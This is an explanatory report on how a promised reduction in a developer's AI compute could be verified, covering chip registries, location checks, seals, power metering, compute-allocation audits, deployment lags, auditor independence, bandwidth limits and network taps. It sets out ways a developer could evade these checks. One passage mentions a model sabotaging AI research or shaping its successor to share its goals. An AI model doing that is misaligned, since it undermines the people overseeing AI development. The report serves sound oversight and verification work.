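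The verifier also needs a list to compare the numbers with, but no central registry of chips exists yet. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare call for one, including the scheme by Baker and colleagues. The United States already requires some approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, which could be a starting point for a registry.

With a registry, a verifier could ask the developer to send in chips instead of inspecting them on site. Avellar and Grunewald propose choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. If the developer had moved a tenth of the 200,000 H100-equivalents elsewhere, requests for 29 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sending chips would be less disruptive for a developer if they were idle than if they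 were in use. The method shows where chips are but not whether they are switched off, because a chip could be in use until shortly before it was sent.

Seals and cameras can help with that. A seal on a rack door or power switch shows the next inspector whether anyone has opened the door or used the switch. Cameras can alert inspectors sooner. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that nobody can tamper with one unseen, and giving each a built-in key that proves where its pictures come from. They worry that someone could use AI to fake live video. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack. A scanning laser around the racks would also force a cheat to fool two kinds of sensor at once. Nuclear inspectors already use both methods, but their special cameras aren't on general sale.

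Checking location over the internet is better suited to the 300,000 H100-equivalents still running. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be less than about 200 kilometres away. Researchers have tried a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

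A chip that is switched off can't reply to the verifier. The verifier would therefore get no reply from the 200,000 chips that should be off, whether the developer had switched them off as promised or had moved them to a secret hall and kept them off the network.

Power readings work well for checking that racks are off if those racks are metered separately. If the racks declared off share a meter with the 300,000 H100-equivalents still running, which draw 420 megawatts, a 1% error in the reading would be 4.2 megawatts, enough to run 3,000 H100-equivalents in 75 racks. If they have their own supply, its meter should read almost zero, and a single rack drawing 56 kilowatts would be obvious. A verifier should therefore ask the developer to retire whole halls rather than racks scattered among working ones.

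An agreement signed now could immediately use inspections, serial-number checks, seals, cameras and electricity meters. Avellar and Grunewald think random returns and location checks could follow within about a year. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about location checks, because someone who extracts a chip's secret key can make the chip appear to be anywhere, and they think preventing this probably requires more secure chips. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, so a method can be useful to them even if some smugglers beat it. Scher and Thiergart instead assume that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat, which is the better assumption for an agreement between rival states.

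### Idle, sealed, sold or destroyed

The developer could retire its 200,000 H100-equivalents in several ways, and some are much easier to reverse than others. The times below are rough estimates. The estimate for replacing destroyed chips is based on Epoch AI's range for how long newly sold chips take to enter service.

| What happens to the chips | Time to reverse it | Evidence that would show it |
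|---|---|---|
| They stay powered but idle | Minutes | Continuous power and network readings, or job logs |
| They are unpowered and under seal | Hours to days if the racks are still wired, weeks if the boards are in storage | Unbroken seals, cameras, a dead power supply and repeat visits |
| They go to another owner | Days to rent them back, weeks to ship them back | Sale papers, location checks and the new owner's own declaration |
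| They are destroyed | Six weeks to six months to install replacements, if chips are on sale | A working test, matching serial numbers, witnesses to the crushing, and suppliers' records of later purchases |

Idling is the weakest option because an engineer can reverse it by starting a job. A sensor may detect this. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test in which a monitor trained on the electrical current of idle and inference work flagged at least 99.9% of the periods in which the chips were training. But the monitor would have to run continuously, and the developer might reasonably ask why it should pay to power chips it has promised not to use.

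Seals don't stop anyone from turning the power back on, so their value depends on how soon someone checks them. If inspectors came once a month and had no other information, the developer could run all 200,000 H100-equivalents for up to 30 days between visits. That is 6 million chip-days, a fifth of the compute used to train the deleted model. With a live camera or a meter on the power supply, the developer might be able to run the chips for only a few hours before being detected.

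A developer that sells its chips reduces its own stock without reducing the world's. If it rents them instead, it ends its lease and the owner finds another customer. SpaceXAI, an AI developer, already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A rival that wants less AI development overall gains little if 200,000 H100-equivalents move from one laboratory to another. The verifier would at least need the buyer to accept the same limits. It could also search company filings for hidden links between buyer and seller, which Avellar and Grunewald recommend before an export. That search checks the buyer only at the time of the sale and wouldn't reveal a rental agreement made later.

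Destruction is the only option that a developer can't undo, but the developer can still buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025. At that average rate, a developer could replace 200,000 destroyed H100-equivalents in about eight weeks. Any agreement that relies on destruction therefore has to limit purchases as well, and the suppliers' records needed to check that limit are as important as witnesses to the destruction.

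How long a reversal should take depends on how quickly everyone else can react. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies an imagined pause between the United States and China in which inspectors count chips. It finds that the time to react shrinks if the countries keep adding computing power, because a cheat can then reach the frozen limit sooner. *AI breakout time*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a cheat also needs less time to go further if AI models are more capable when a pause begins, since models already help to build their successors. Seals that give two weeks' warning might therefore be enough in the first year of an agreement but not in the fifth.

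### Chips that can't train

All the options except destruction leave chips that could train a new model. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian, published the working paper proposing inference-only chips. Under their plan, which they call a "hardwired pause", only such chips would be made, perhaps for ten years. Owners would phase out older chips as the new ones became plentiful.

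The new chips would restrict certain operations that training needs but inference doesn't. Holliday told Nautilus that designers could also make the chips run only approved models. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three members of the group describe an extreme version in which the factory builds one approved model's weights into the chip. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them while a better model comes out every few months. A pause on new models would remove that problem. The group would also allow training-capable chips at internationally governed research sites, where scientists would declare their work.

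AI chips can be counted because their production depends on a few suppliers, and the plan relies on those same suppliers. Each of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and the mirrors come from a single German company. Fithian adds that businesses have a strong reason to report expensive computers to the tax authorities because they can deduct the cost.

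He also argues that a violation would have to be enormous. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. If its chips were as powerful as OpenAI's, a site that size could roughly repeat the Astra run in the same time. The group's stronger claim is that going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. That should hold for a while, though the group concedes that more efficient training would weaken it.

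The group raises several other objections to its own plan. Politicians may lack the patience to keep a pause going, and inspectors would have to watch chip factories closely. Companies that already own frontier models could become protected monopolies unless governments regulated them. A small model trained on a single computer might be impossible to detect, although the plan isn't aimed at such models.

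Reinforcement learning poses a technical problem too, because the model's attempts at tasks are inference and only updating its weights is training. A developer might run the attempts openly on inference-only chips and the updates on a much smaller hidden cluster. Restricting the inference-only chips to approved models would make this harder, because each update produces a new version that wouldn't be on the approved list.

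Existing chips are the biggest difficulty, and the group admits that a pause might not last without a sufficiently complete census of them. New chip designs would not affect 60,000 H100-equivalents already in an undeclared hall. They also would not affect the 300,000 that the developer in the example may keep running, which could still train models until the developer replaced them.

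## Auditing a developer's own records of how it used its compute

The developer's own systems can record what each chip ran, for how long, and who started the job. These records can show how the 300,000 H100-equivalents that stay on are used, which a count of chips can't. In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), which turns such records into a regular report that an outside auditor checks. Lifland considers VCAD crucial to nearly every plan for slowing AI without switching off the chips.

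Even a plan that switches off chips needs some audit of how the developer uses the rest. Suppose the developer used 320,000 of its original 500,000 H100-equivalents (64%) for capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI models more capable. It could switch off 200,000 as promised and give 250,000 of the remaining 300,000 to that research. Its total compute would fall by 40%, but its compute for capabilities research would fall by only 22%.

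### From a log to a published percentage

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company would produce the report. The company first logs every workload (any single job on its chips). Each entry gives the type of chip, the time window, the account or person responsible, and the number of GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). A research entry also identifies the job's code and data, and links to any jobs or AI agents the job started and to the agent, if any, that started it. An auditor can use these links to trace a chain of jobs back to its origin.

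For inference, the log records which model ran, how much text it processed, and whether the output feeds into training. It includes the transcript unless the customer has "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the developer doesn't keep the customer's text. The missing transcripts are a gap because such a customer could be a partner company doing research for the developer. Dean and Larsen devote an appendix to classifying this compute.

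The company then converts all its GPU-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and has AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, to include training, experiments on algorithms, data preparation, and internal inference that supports any of these. A project that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. They admit that they can't define the category precisely and that there are many edge cases.

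Next, the developer estimates idle compute, which includes spare chips, breakdowns and new racks that haven't entered service. An auditor who has counted 300,000 H100-equivalents knows that logged work and idle time must add up to 100.8 million H100-hours over two weeks. If the developer deletes a job from the log, it has to report those hours as idle time, which the auditor can check against power readings.

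Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks. Each report would give the shares, the conversion ratios, the method, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research. The company would pick these at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. An independent auditor would verify the whole report.

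Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures on compute use through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law as soon as possible. Executives could still lie, or employees could conspire without their knowledge. But Dean and Larsen expect a chief executive who is liable for the figures to have staff check them carefully.

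### From 64% to 19%

Two hypothetical disclosures illustrate what a slowdown would look like. In the second, the company has moved most of its research compute to serving customers and to safety work.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
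| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row shows how easily a category can become ambiguous. Dean and Larsen describe this work as a subset of serving customers, but the first disclosure adds up to 100% only if the 2% is separate. They count it towards capabilities, which brings the two totals to 66% and 20%. (The 1% in the last column is the difference between their 20% total and the 19% for research.)

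These are shares, so a growing company could meet its target without doing less research. If the developer had kept all 500,000 H100-equivalents, a fall from 64% to 19% would have cut its research compute from 320,000 to 95,000. But 19% of 1.68 million is also about 320,000, and if the developer's stock grew as fast as OpenAI's did in 2025, its research compute would return to that level in about ten months. A drawdown in research therefore needs a limit in H100-equivalents as well as a percentage.

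In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15% cap, which the company in the second disclosure would exceed. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration as AI takes over AI research. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent a disaster and would use it to set up stronger rules. They also say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any single detail.

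### How far one choice moves the result

Lawmakers often measure AI by the number of operations used to train a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold applies to one model at a time. VCAD covers a whole company, including experiments that never lead to a model, so Dean and Larsen count chip time and convert it.

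No conversion ratio is right for every job, because a new chip may be three times as fast as an old one at one task and only twice as fast at another. Suppose the developer's remaining stock consists of 100,000 H100s and 80,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, each counted as 2.5 H100s. It reports 19% for capabilities research, or 57,000 H100-equivalents, all of it on 22,800 GB200s. The share is then

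(22,800 × r) ÷ (100,000 + 80,000 × r)

where r is the number of H100s that one GB200 counts for. The first three rows below show the effect of changing r. In the other rows, r stays at 2.5 but something else in the report is wrong.

| What the auditor assumes or discovers | Share for capabilities research |
|---|---|
| A GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, as reported | 19% |
| A GB200 counts as 2 H100s | 17.5% |
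| A GB200 counts as 3 H100s | 20.1% |
| Half of the "idle" chips were running experiments | 22.5% |
| One job using 15,000 H100-equivalents, logged as safety research, was capabilities research | 24% |
| A hidden hall of 60,000 H100-equivalents was doing only capabilities research | 32.5% |

A dispute over the ratio changes the result by less than two percentage points. That could still decide whether the developer has broken a 20% cap, but the parties can avoid the dispute by fixing the ratios before the reporting period begins. Reclassifying a single large job changes the result by five points, and the parties can't agree on the job's classification in advance because it may not exist yet.

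The 30 project descriptions offer some protection. The developer reports 33,000 H100-equivalents of other research. If a tenth of that is disguised capabilities work, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including some of it. But if the descriptions are so vague that a reader recognises the disguised work only a quarter of the time, the chance of detection falls to 53%.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a way to avoid this judgment. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish all the code and results, apart from approved exceptions. A company could still use that compute for capabilities research, but it would be paying for work that benefited its competitors. An auditor would mainly need to check that the company had published everything. However, safety researchers might avoid using the company's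 best code because publication would reveal it, which could make their work less useful. The group would therefore set the minimum at about 5% at first and raise it to perhaps 25% after adjusting the rules.

The same post proposed that at least 70% of compute should serve outside customers. This is easier to check than a limit on research because customers have their own bills, which an auditor could compare with the log. The developer would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise, a friendly customer could run the developer's research and send back the results.

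### Three weaknesses and a 6% estimate

According to Lifland, an auditor must separately confirm that the compute it can see is allocated as the developer claims and that there isn't more compute elsewhere. The log helps only with the first task. For the second, the auditor would need the searches and supplier records that verifiers use to count chips.

A second weakness is that the developer's own log doesn't cover research done on another company's chips. Dean and Larsen worry most about this and about the third weakness, misclassified research, because both can occur without anyone telling an outright lie. Once a company has to meet a target, its managers have a reason to outsource work, and its researchers have a reason to describe borderline projects as safety work. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report explicitly deny both practices, which would make a false report easier to punish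 but wouldn't make it easier to detect.

They conclude that the basic version of VCAD isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even with that incentive.

If the 6% refers to all of the company's compute, it amounts to 18,000 of the developer's 300,000 H100-equivalents. Retraining the deleted model on that many would take more than four and a half years, so an audit that accurate could rule out a secret repeat of the run. It would be much less suitable for enforcing a cap, because a developer that reported 12% could really be at 18%. To be sure the developer was below 15%, an auditor would have to insist on a report of 9% or less.

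The estimate assumes that companies accept the extra measures, and its accuracy depends on how well it identifies the possible ways to cheat. It is based on reasoning about possible attacks, not on a trial, and no developer appears to have published a VCAD report yet. The AI Futures Project had already called for pilots in August, including tests of how to verify the share of compute that serves customers, before any rule depends on that verification.

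A pilot could replace guesses about how often the auditor misses mislabelled jobs with a measured rate. Some of the developer's staff could plant 100 such jobs in the log, with different sizes and cover stories, and count how many the auditor found. Nuclear scientists similarly tested their graphite measurements on a British reactor whose history they knew. The pilot wouldn't measure how well the auditor finds hidden chips.

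### Limiting the compute or delaying the model

A cap limits how much compute goes into capabilities research. Another way to slow research is to restrict which models may help with it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a LessWrong post by Lifland and Dean (elifland and romeo, 2026), distinguishes two such restrictions. Under a lag, researchers may use only models that are at least a certain number of months old, or no more capable than models of that age. Under a freeze, they may not use any model above a fixed capability level.

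To enforce a cap, an auditor has to know the size and purpose of every job, but not which model it used. To enforce a lag, the auditor has to know which model each research job used and when that model finished training. Conversion ratios don't matter under a lag, since running a banned model breaks the rule on any number of chips, but small amounts of hidden compute matter more. If the developer hid 3,000 H100-equivalents and used them for research, the true share of its compute used for research would rise from 19% to 19.8%, which is trivial under most caps. Under a lag, the same chips could run a banned model that writes code for the developer's researchers every day.

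Lifland argues that a lag needs much the same audit as a cap. The auditor has to separate internal from external work, check that the company isn't doing research through publicly available models (its own or a competitor's), and account for all the compute. A lag that covers every kind of AI research does make classification simpler, because the auditor doesn't have to separate safety work from capabilities work, but exempting safety work would make that separation necessary again.

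*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for a law and measures that Anthropic would try voluntarily. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. During those 14 days, it can still use the model for security and safety research if it judges the model safe to use internally. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work, and that nobody outside the company can check this. An evaluator with access to the logs could check the dates, but would still have to judge whether each exempt project was security or safety research.

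Amodei wants a law with a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants regulators to block training or deployment, rather than cap compute, when a model passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He proposed no values for the thresholds. An auditor would then need to measure capabilities as well as compute.

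The start of a waiting period can be hard to determine, because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting the clock when the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the weights, so the developer can't later substitute a different checkpoint. Until the wait ends, the developer may only test that checkpoint for safety or continue training it. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, and the auditor could make an exception for one named checkpoint in an emergency. The filing date would be hard to dispute, but the auditor would also have to know which weights were running on the developer's chips, because a developer that meant to cheat wouldn't file a hash.

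The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger favours blocking internal use over reallocating compute, mostly as part of a system in which assessors judge the risk of each model. The case for restricting internal use is that, as the AI Futures Project explained in August, a lag before internal use delays the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its own goals. A cap on compute lets the newest model do such work at once, though on fewer chips. A lag also has the greatest effect if AI research speeds up sharply, which is when a delay is most valuable. People who doubt that this will happen can accept a lag more easily, since they expect to lose little by it. The public may also get to use a model before the company's own researchers do, which gives society more time to respond.

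Lifland and Dean reply that a cap is about as good as a lag, or slightly better, though they say they could easily change their minds. They value a cap's immediate effect and concede that a lag has long-term advantages. They would combine the two if politics weren't a concern, but would support either one if it were much easier to get adopted. Their position is closer to Hubinger's than this suggests, because their group wrote in August that a well-run system of risk assessments would be better than either a fixed cap or a fixed lag. The group worried that such a system depends on an assessor's judgment, which companies would try to influence and a government could abuse. A logged number is a cruder measure, but an outsider can more easily show that it is wrong.

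A rule may also apply only once a certain condition is met. IFP, a US think tank, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and encouraging companies that cross one to move resources elsewhere, for example to serving customers. The verifier would then have to establish both when the company crossed the threshold and where its compute went afterwards.

If several companies agreed on a cap, they could also face challenges under competition law. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that US courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. The firm recommends involving the government and possibly passing a law to protect such agreements.

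### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors can have full access and still report what their client wants to hear. The best evidence is an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Each industrial plant there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its emissions. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent staff who repeated the measurements for the researchers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

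The researchers randomly split 473 plants into two groups for two years. Plants in one group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, mainly those that had been polluting most.

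The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate their effects. But it does show that certification alone wasn't enough, because the state had approved the auditors in both groups.

Most of the package could be adapted to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, an agency could assign auditors at random, and a second team could reclassify a random sample of jobs. Random assignment would be less effective than it was in Gujarat, because few organisations have the skills to audit a frontier developer and the same auditors would soon return to the same companies. Repeat checks would also be less conclusive, because two honest auditors can disagree about whether an experiment counts as capabilities research, whereas a second reading from a chimney shows whether the first was honest. The second team could still catch an auditor whose decisions on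 unclear cases all favoured the developer.

Financial auditing offers a partial solution. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took the choice of a listed company's auditor away from the managers whose figures are audited and gave it to a committee of independent directors. It also created a public body that inspects the audit firms. This arrangement is weaker than Gujarat's central fund because the company still pays its auditor.

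Outside investigators can depend on the AI company they are investigating even if they charge no fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 of model use for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A central fund could pay for the AI that auditors need for reading a compute log, preferably a model from a company other than the one being audited.

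### Who has access now

Laws on frontier AI mostly apply to products that companies release, but verifying a developer's promised reductions mainly involves checking what it does internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined 2025 US and EU rules and found that ambiguities in their scope could let internal systems escape oversight. An auditor appointed under such rules might have no right to see the log entries on internal use, which matter most for this kind of audit.

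California is trying to increase the supply of qualified auditors. Stan reports that the state passed SB 813 to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, at least a year after Larsen and Dean want their cap to begin. Given what happened in Gujarat, certification looks useful but insufficient. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses AI audits. How much either measure helps verify a drawdown depends on whether auditors can see internal workloads and on who hires them.

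The White House accord has earlier deadlines but is voluntary. On 3 December 2026, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss how to carry it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. They will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones covers how the companies divide their compute. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

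Plans for embedded evaluators are further along. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow down, starting by bringing independent evaluators into the companies. Holland & Knight describe the proposed access as continuous and similar to an employee's, covering internal systems, training and safety practices. Evaluators with that access could read a compute log if the company kept one, but they couldn't find chips the company had left out of it. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept such evaluators, and OpenAI signed its first agreements in November, though for work on alignment and safeguards.

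METR has since completed what it calls a deep-access investigation at Anthropic, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate used data on unreleased models, which outsiders couldn't have tested. A verifier needs this kind of estimate to tell whether a cap is slowing progress, but it doesn't show how Anthropic divided its compute. Anthropic also redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of what might hold progress back. METR said the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk, so readers can't check part of its reasoning.

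## Tests of methods that check what AI chips are doing

An auditor who reads a developer's log relies on the developer's own software to have recorded every job, so engineers are testing ways to check the machines directly. In the running example, 300,000 H100-equivalents in 7,500 racks stay on, and the verifier wants to confirm that they are serving customers and not secretly retraining the deleted model, which would take them about 100 days.

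### Slowing the connections between racks

When thousands of chips train one model, each group of chips works on different data and calculates its own changes to the weights. The groups have to combine their changes after every step, every few seconds, so data centres link the racks with a very fast "back-end" network. Answering a customer's question needs much less communication between racks, because most of the work can stay inside one rack and only text has to enter and leave.

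The AI Futures Project therefore proposes removing the back-end network from chips that are only supposed to do inference. That wouldn't achieve much alone, because each rack also has an ordinary network connection, which by a rough estimate can carry about a terabyte a second. The verifier would have to limit that connection too.

Suppose the limit is 10 megabytes a second for each rack, and the deleted model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. A full update to the model is then one terabyte, and sending it takes

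1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000,000 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

If a training step takes 10 seconds of computing, a developer that exchanged full updates after every step would train about 10,000 times more slowly, and the 100-day run would take more than 2,700 years. Customers who want text would notice much less of a slowdown. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the packaging around each token sent to a customer at about 200 bytes, so ten megabytes a second is enough for about 50,000 tokens a second.

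But a developer can avoid exchanging full updates after every step by using low-communication training, in which each rack trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares a compressed summary of what changed. One group used this method to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, sharing updates every 30 steps and compressing them 146-fold. With the same settings, a trillion-weight update that starts at four bytes per weight shrinks from 4 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes. Sending it takes 46 minutes, and the 30 steps between updates take 5 minutes. Training is then about 10 times slower instead of 10,000 times, so the 100-day run takes about 1,000 days.

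If the racks shared updates only every 300 steps, they would compute for 50 minutes and send for 46, so training would take about twice as long. They might lose almost no time if they could send one update while computing the next. Nobody knows whether a frontier model would still learn properly under those conditions. Covenant-72B used 20 copies of the model, while the developer in the example would have up to 7,500, each having to fit in a single rack. The limit slows training, but how much depends on research that is still improving.

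Reinforcement learning is a harder case because, as with inference-only chips, a small hidden cluster could calculate the updates and send them to racks that openly run the model's attempts at tasks. If an update changed only a small part of the model and took up 10 gigabytes, each rack would receive it in 17 minutes at 10 megabytes a second. Products that handle video also need a much higher data limit, which a developer could use to send weights instead.

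A bandwidth limit is attractive because the verifier learns nothing about the developer's models or customers. The verifier has to trust only that the limiters work and that no other cable connects the racks, and inspectors can look for extra cables. Regularly erasing each rack's memory would also stop the rack from building up changes between exchanges, though Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this takes about 24 hours on one of Nvidia's GB200 systems, or 43 minutes if the disks aren't erased.

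### One request, from recording to rerun

The verifier could also record everything that enters and leaves the racks and check a sample of it later. The researcher Naci Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a design for two governments that don't trust each other.

Suppose a customer asks the developer's model a question. The question reaches the data centre as pulses of light in a fibre, and a splitter with no electronics diverts a copy of the light to a recorder called a network tap. The tap calculates a hash of each packet of data and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer stores the full data. The hashes are commitments, which means the verifier can't read the question from them, but the developer can no longer change it unnoticed. The tap does the same with the model's answer.

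Some days later, the verifier picks a stretch of time at random. The developer must load everything it stored for that period into an evaluation environment, a set of computers in its own building with no connection to the outside. Those computers hash the stored data again and compare the results with the verifier's list. If the developer has altered even one character, the hashes won't match. The computers then rerun the customer's question through the declared model and compare the new answer with the recorded one. The verifier receives only a result in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, such as "match" or "no match".

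A mismatch could come from cheating, a faulty chip or a bug in the evaluation software. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure typical false alarms before the system is used and to agree on how much more the developer must disclose after each kind of mismatch. They would also need to limit unexplained faults, since an evaluation computer could be rigged to leak a secret to the verifier, one bit at a time, through deliberate failures.

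The design doesn't require either government to trust the other's processors. Both governments inspect the splitters and one-way links, which are simple enough to take apart in a laboratory, and use separately built processors to check each other's results. Cankaya points out that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

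Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and can be installed within weeks or months. Nobody has built the whole system yet, and Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes in the draft. Cankaya also assumes that the verifier already knows about every data centre.

What the taps can show depends on where they are placed. According to Cankaya's earlier research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, engineers can add them to existing data centres, on links to the outside or within the building. Taps on the outside links are cheaper because there are fewer links. But *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* acknowledges that these taps don't directly prevent a hidden job inside the building, though they make it hard to get the results out. A developer could train a model inside and carry it out on a disk,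 so this arrangement also needs guards or searches at the door.

### Can a recorder keep up?

Amodo Design, the hardware firm that piloted rerunning work on a rack of Nvidia chips, has tested the recording step. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* sets a target of 400 gigabits (about 50 gigabytes) a second on one link. At that speed, a link can carry up to 595 million of the smallest packets a second.

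The number of packets determines how long each hash has to be. At the maximum rate, two different packets would share a 64-bit hash by chance after about 9 seconds on average, according to the standard formula that Amodo Design uses. With a 128-bit hash, this would take more than 1,200 years.

Amodo Design first measured hashing on data already in a server's memory. A 32-core processor could hash 400 gigabits a second with every algorithm except BLAKE3, which reached that speed only with larger inputs. A specialised network processor, Nvidia's BlueField-3, reached only about 162 gigabits a second because it had to move each packet in and out of memory.

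The results were worse when a second server sent real traffic over a cable. The receiving server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but not with packets of 512 bytes or less, whichever algorithm it used. Large transfers in AI data centres often use packets of up to 9,000 bytes, so the shortfall might rarely matter with an honest developer, but a dishonest one could send small packets to overload the recorder. The verifier would have to limit small packets or treat any gap in the record as a violation.

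The fastest algorithms also depended on a secret key, and anyone who learned the key could forge records. BLAKE3 doesn't need a key in this use, but it kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes.

Newer links run at 1.6 terabits a second, four times Amodo Design's target, and Amodo Design says they are difficult to record with current hardware. Its server-based recorder would also need a large server for each link. The bandwidth limit of 10 megabytes a second per rack would make recording much easier. All 7,500 racks in the example could together send at most 75 gigabytes a second, which would fill only one and a half of the links that Amodo Design tested.

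### Getting the same answer twice

Rerunning a question is useful only if an honest rerun gives the same answer, and AI chips don't guarantee that. They round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip kept only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

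A chip may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other customers it is serving, which can slightly change the results. When two possible next words have almost equal scores, that small change can affect which one the model picks. Every later word depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may be different too.

A developer can avoid this with software that always adds numbers in the same order. The AI company Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of about 5%, which suggests that the method is practical, though the slowdown could be larger on another company's system. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that also fixes the type of chip. Its operators publish a signed receipt for each answer and put up a deposit. If someone challenges an answer, other machines rerun it exactly.

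A verifier may be able to check a job by rerunning only part of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system called AFTUNE, in which the developer records the state of the calculation at intervals and commits to those records. The verifier then picks one block of the model's layers and reruns only that block. AFTUNE also works for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, so a verifier could use something like it to check a training job that an agreement permits.

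### Who trusts the machine that does the rerun

A small machine is enough for reruns. Suppose the verifier gets 3,000 H100-equivalents, 1% of the number still running, and each rerun takes 10 times as much computing as the original because the machine uses different chips. The verifier could then check one job in 1,000. A developer that slipped in 3,000 jobs that couldn't be reproduced would have about a 95% chance of being caught, by the same arithmetic as for opening racks.

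The two sides still have to decide whose hardware to use. If the verifier trusts the machine, it can be sure which program and weights produced the answer, and can compare both with a list of approved models. But the developer has to put its weights, its code and its customers' conversations into a machine that its rival may have built.

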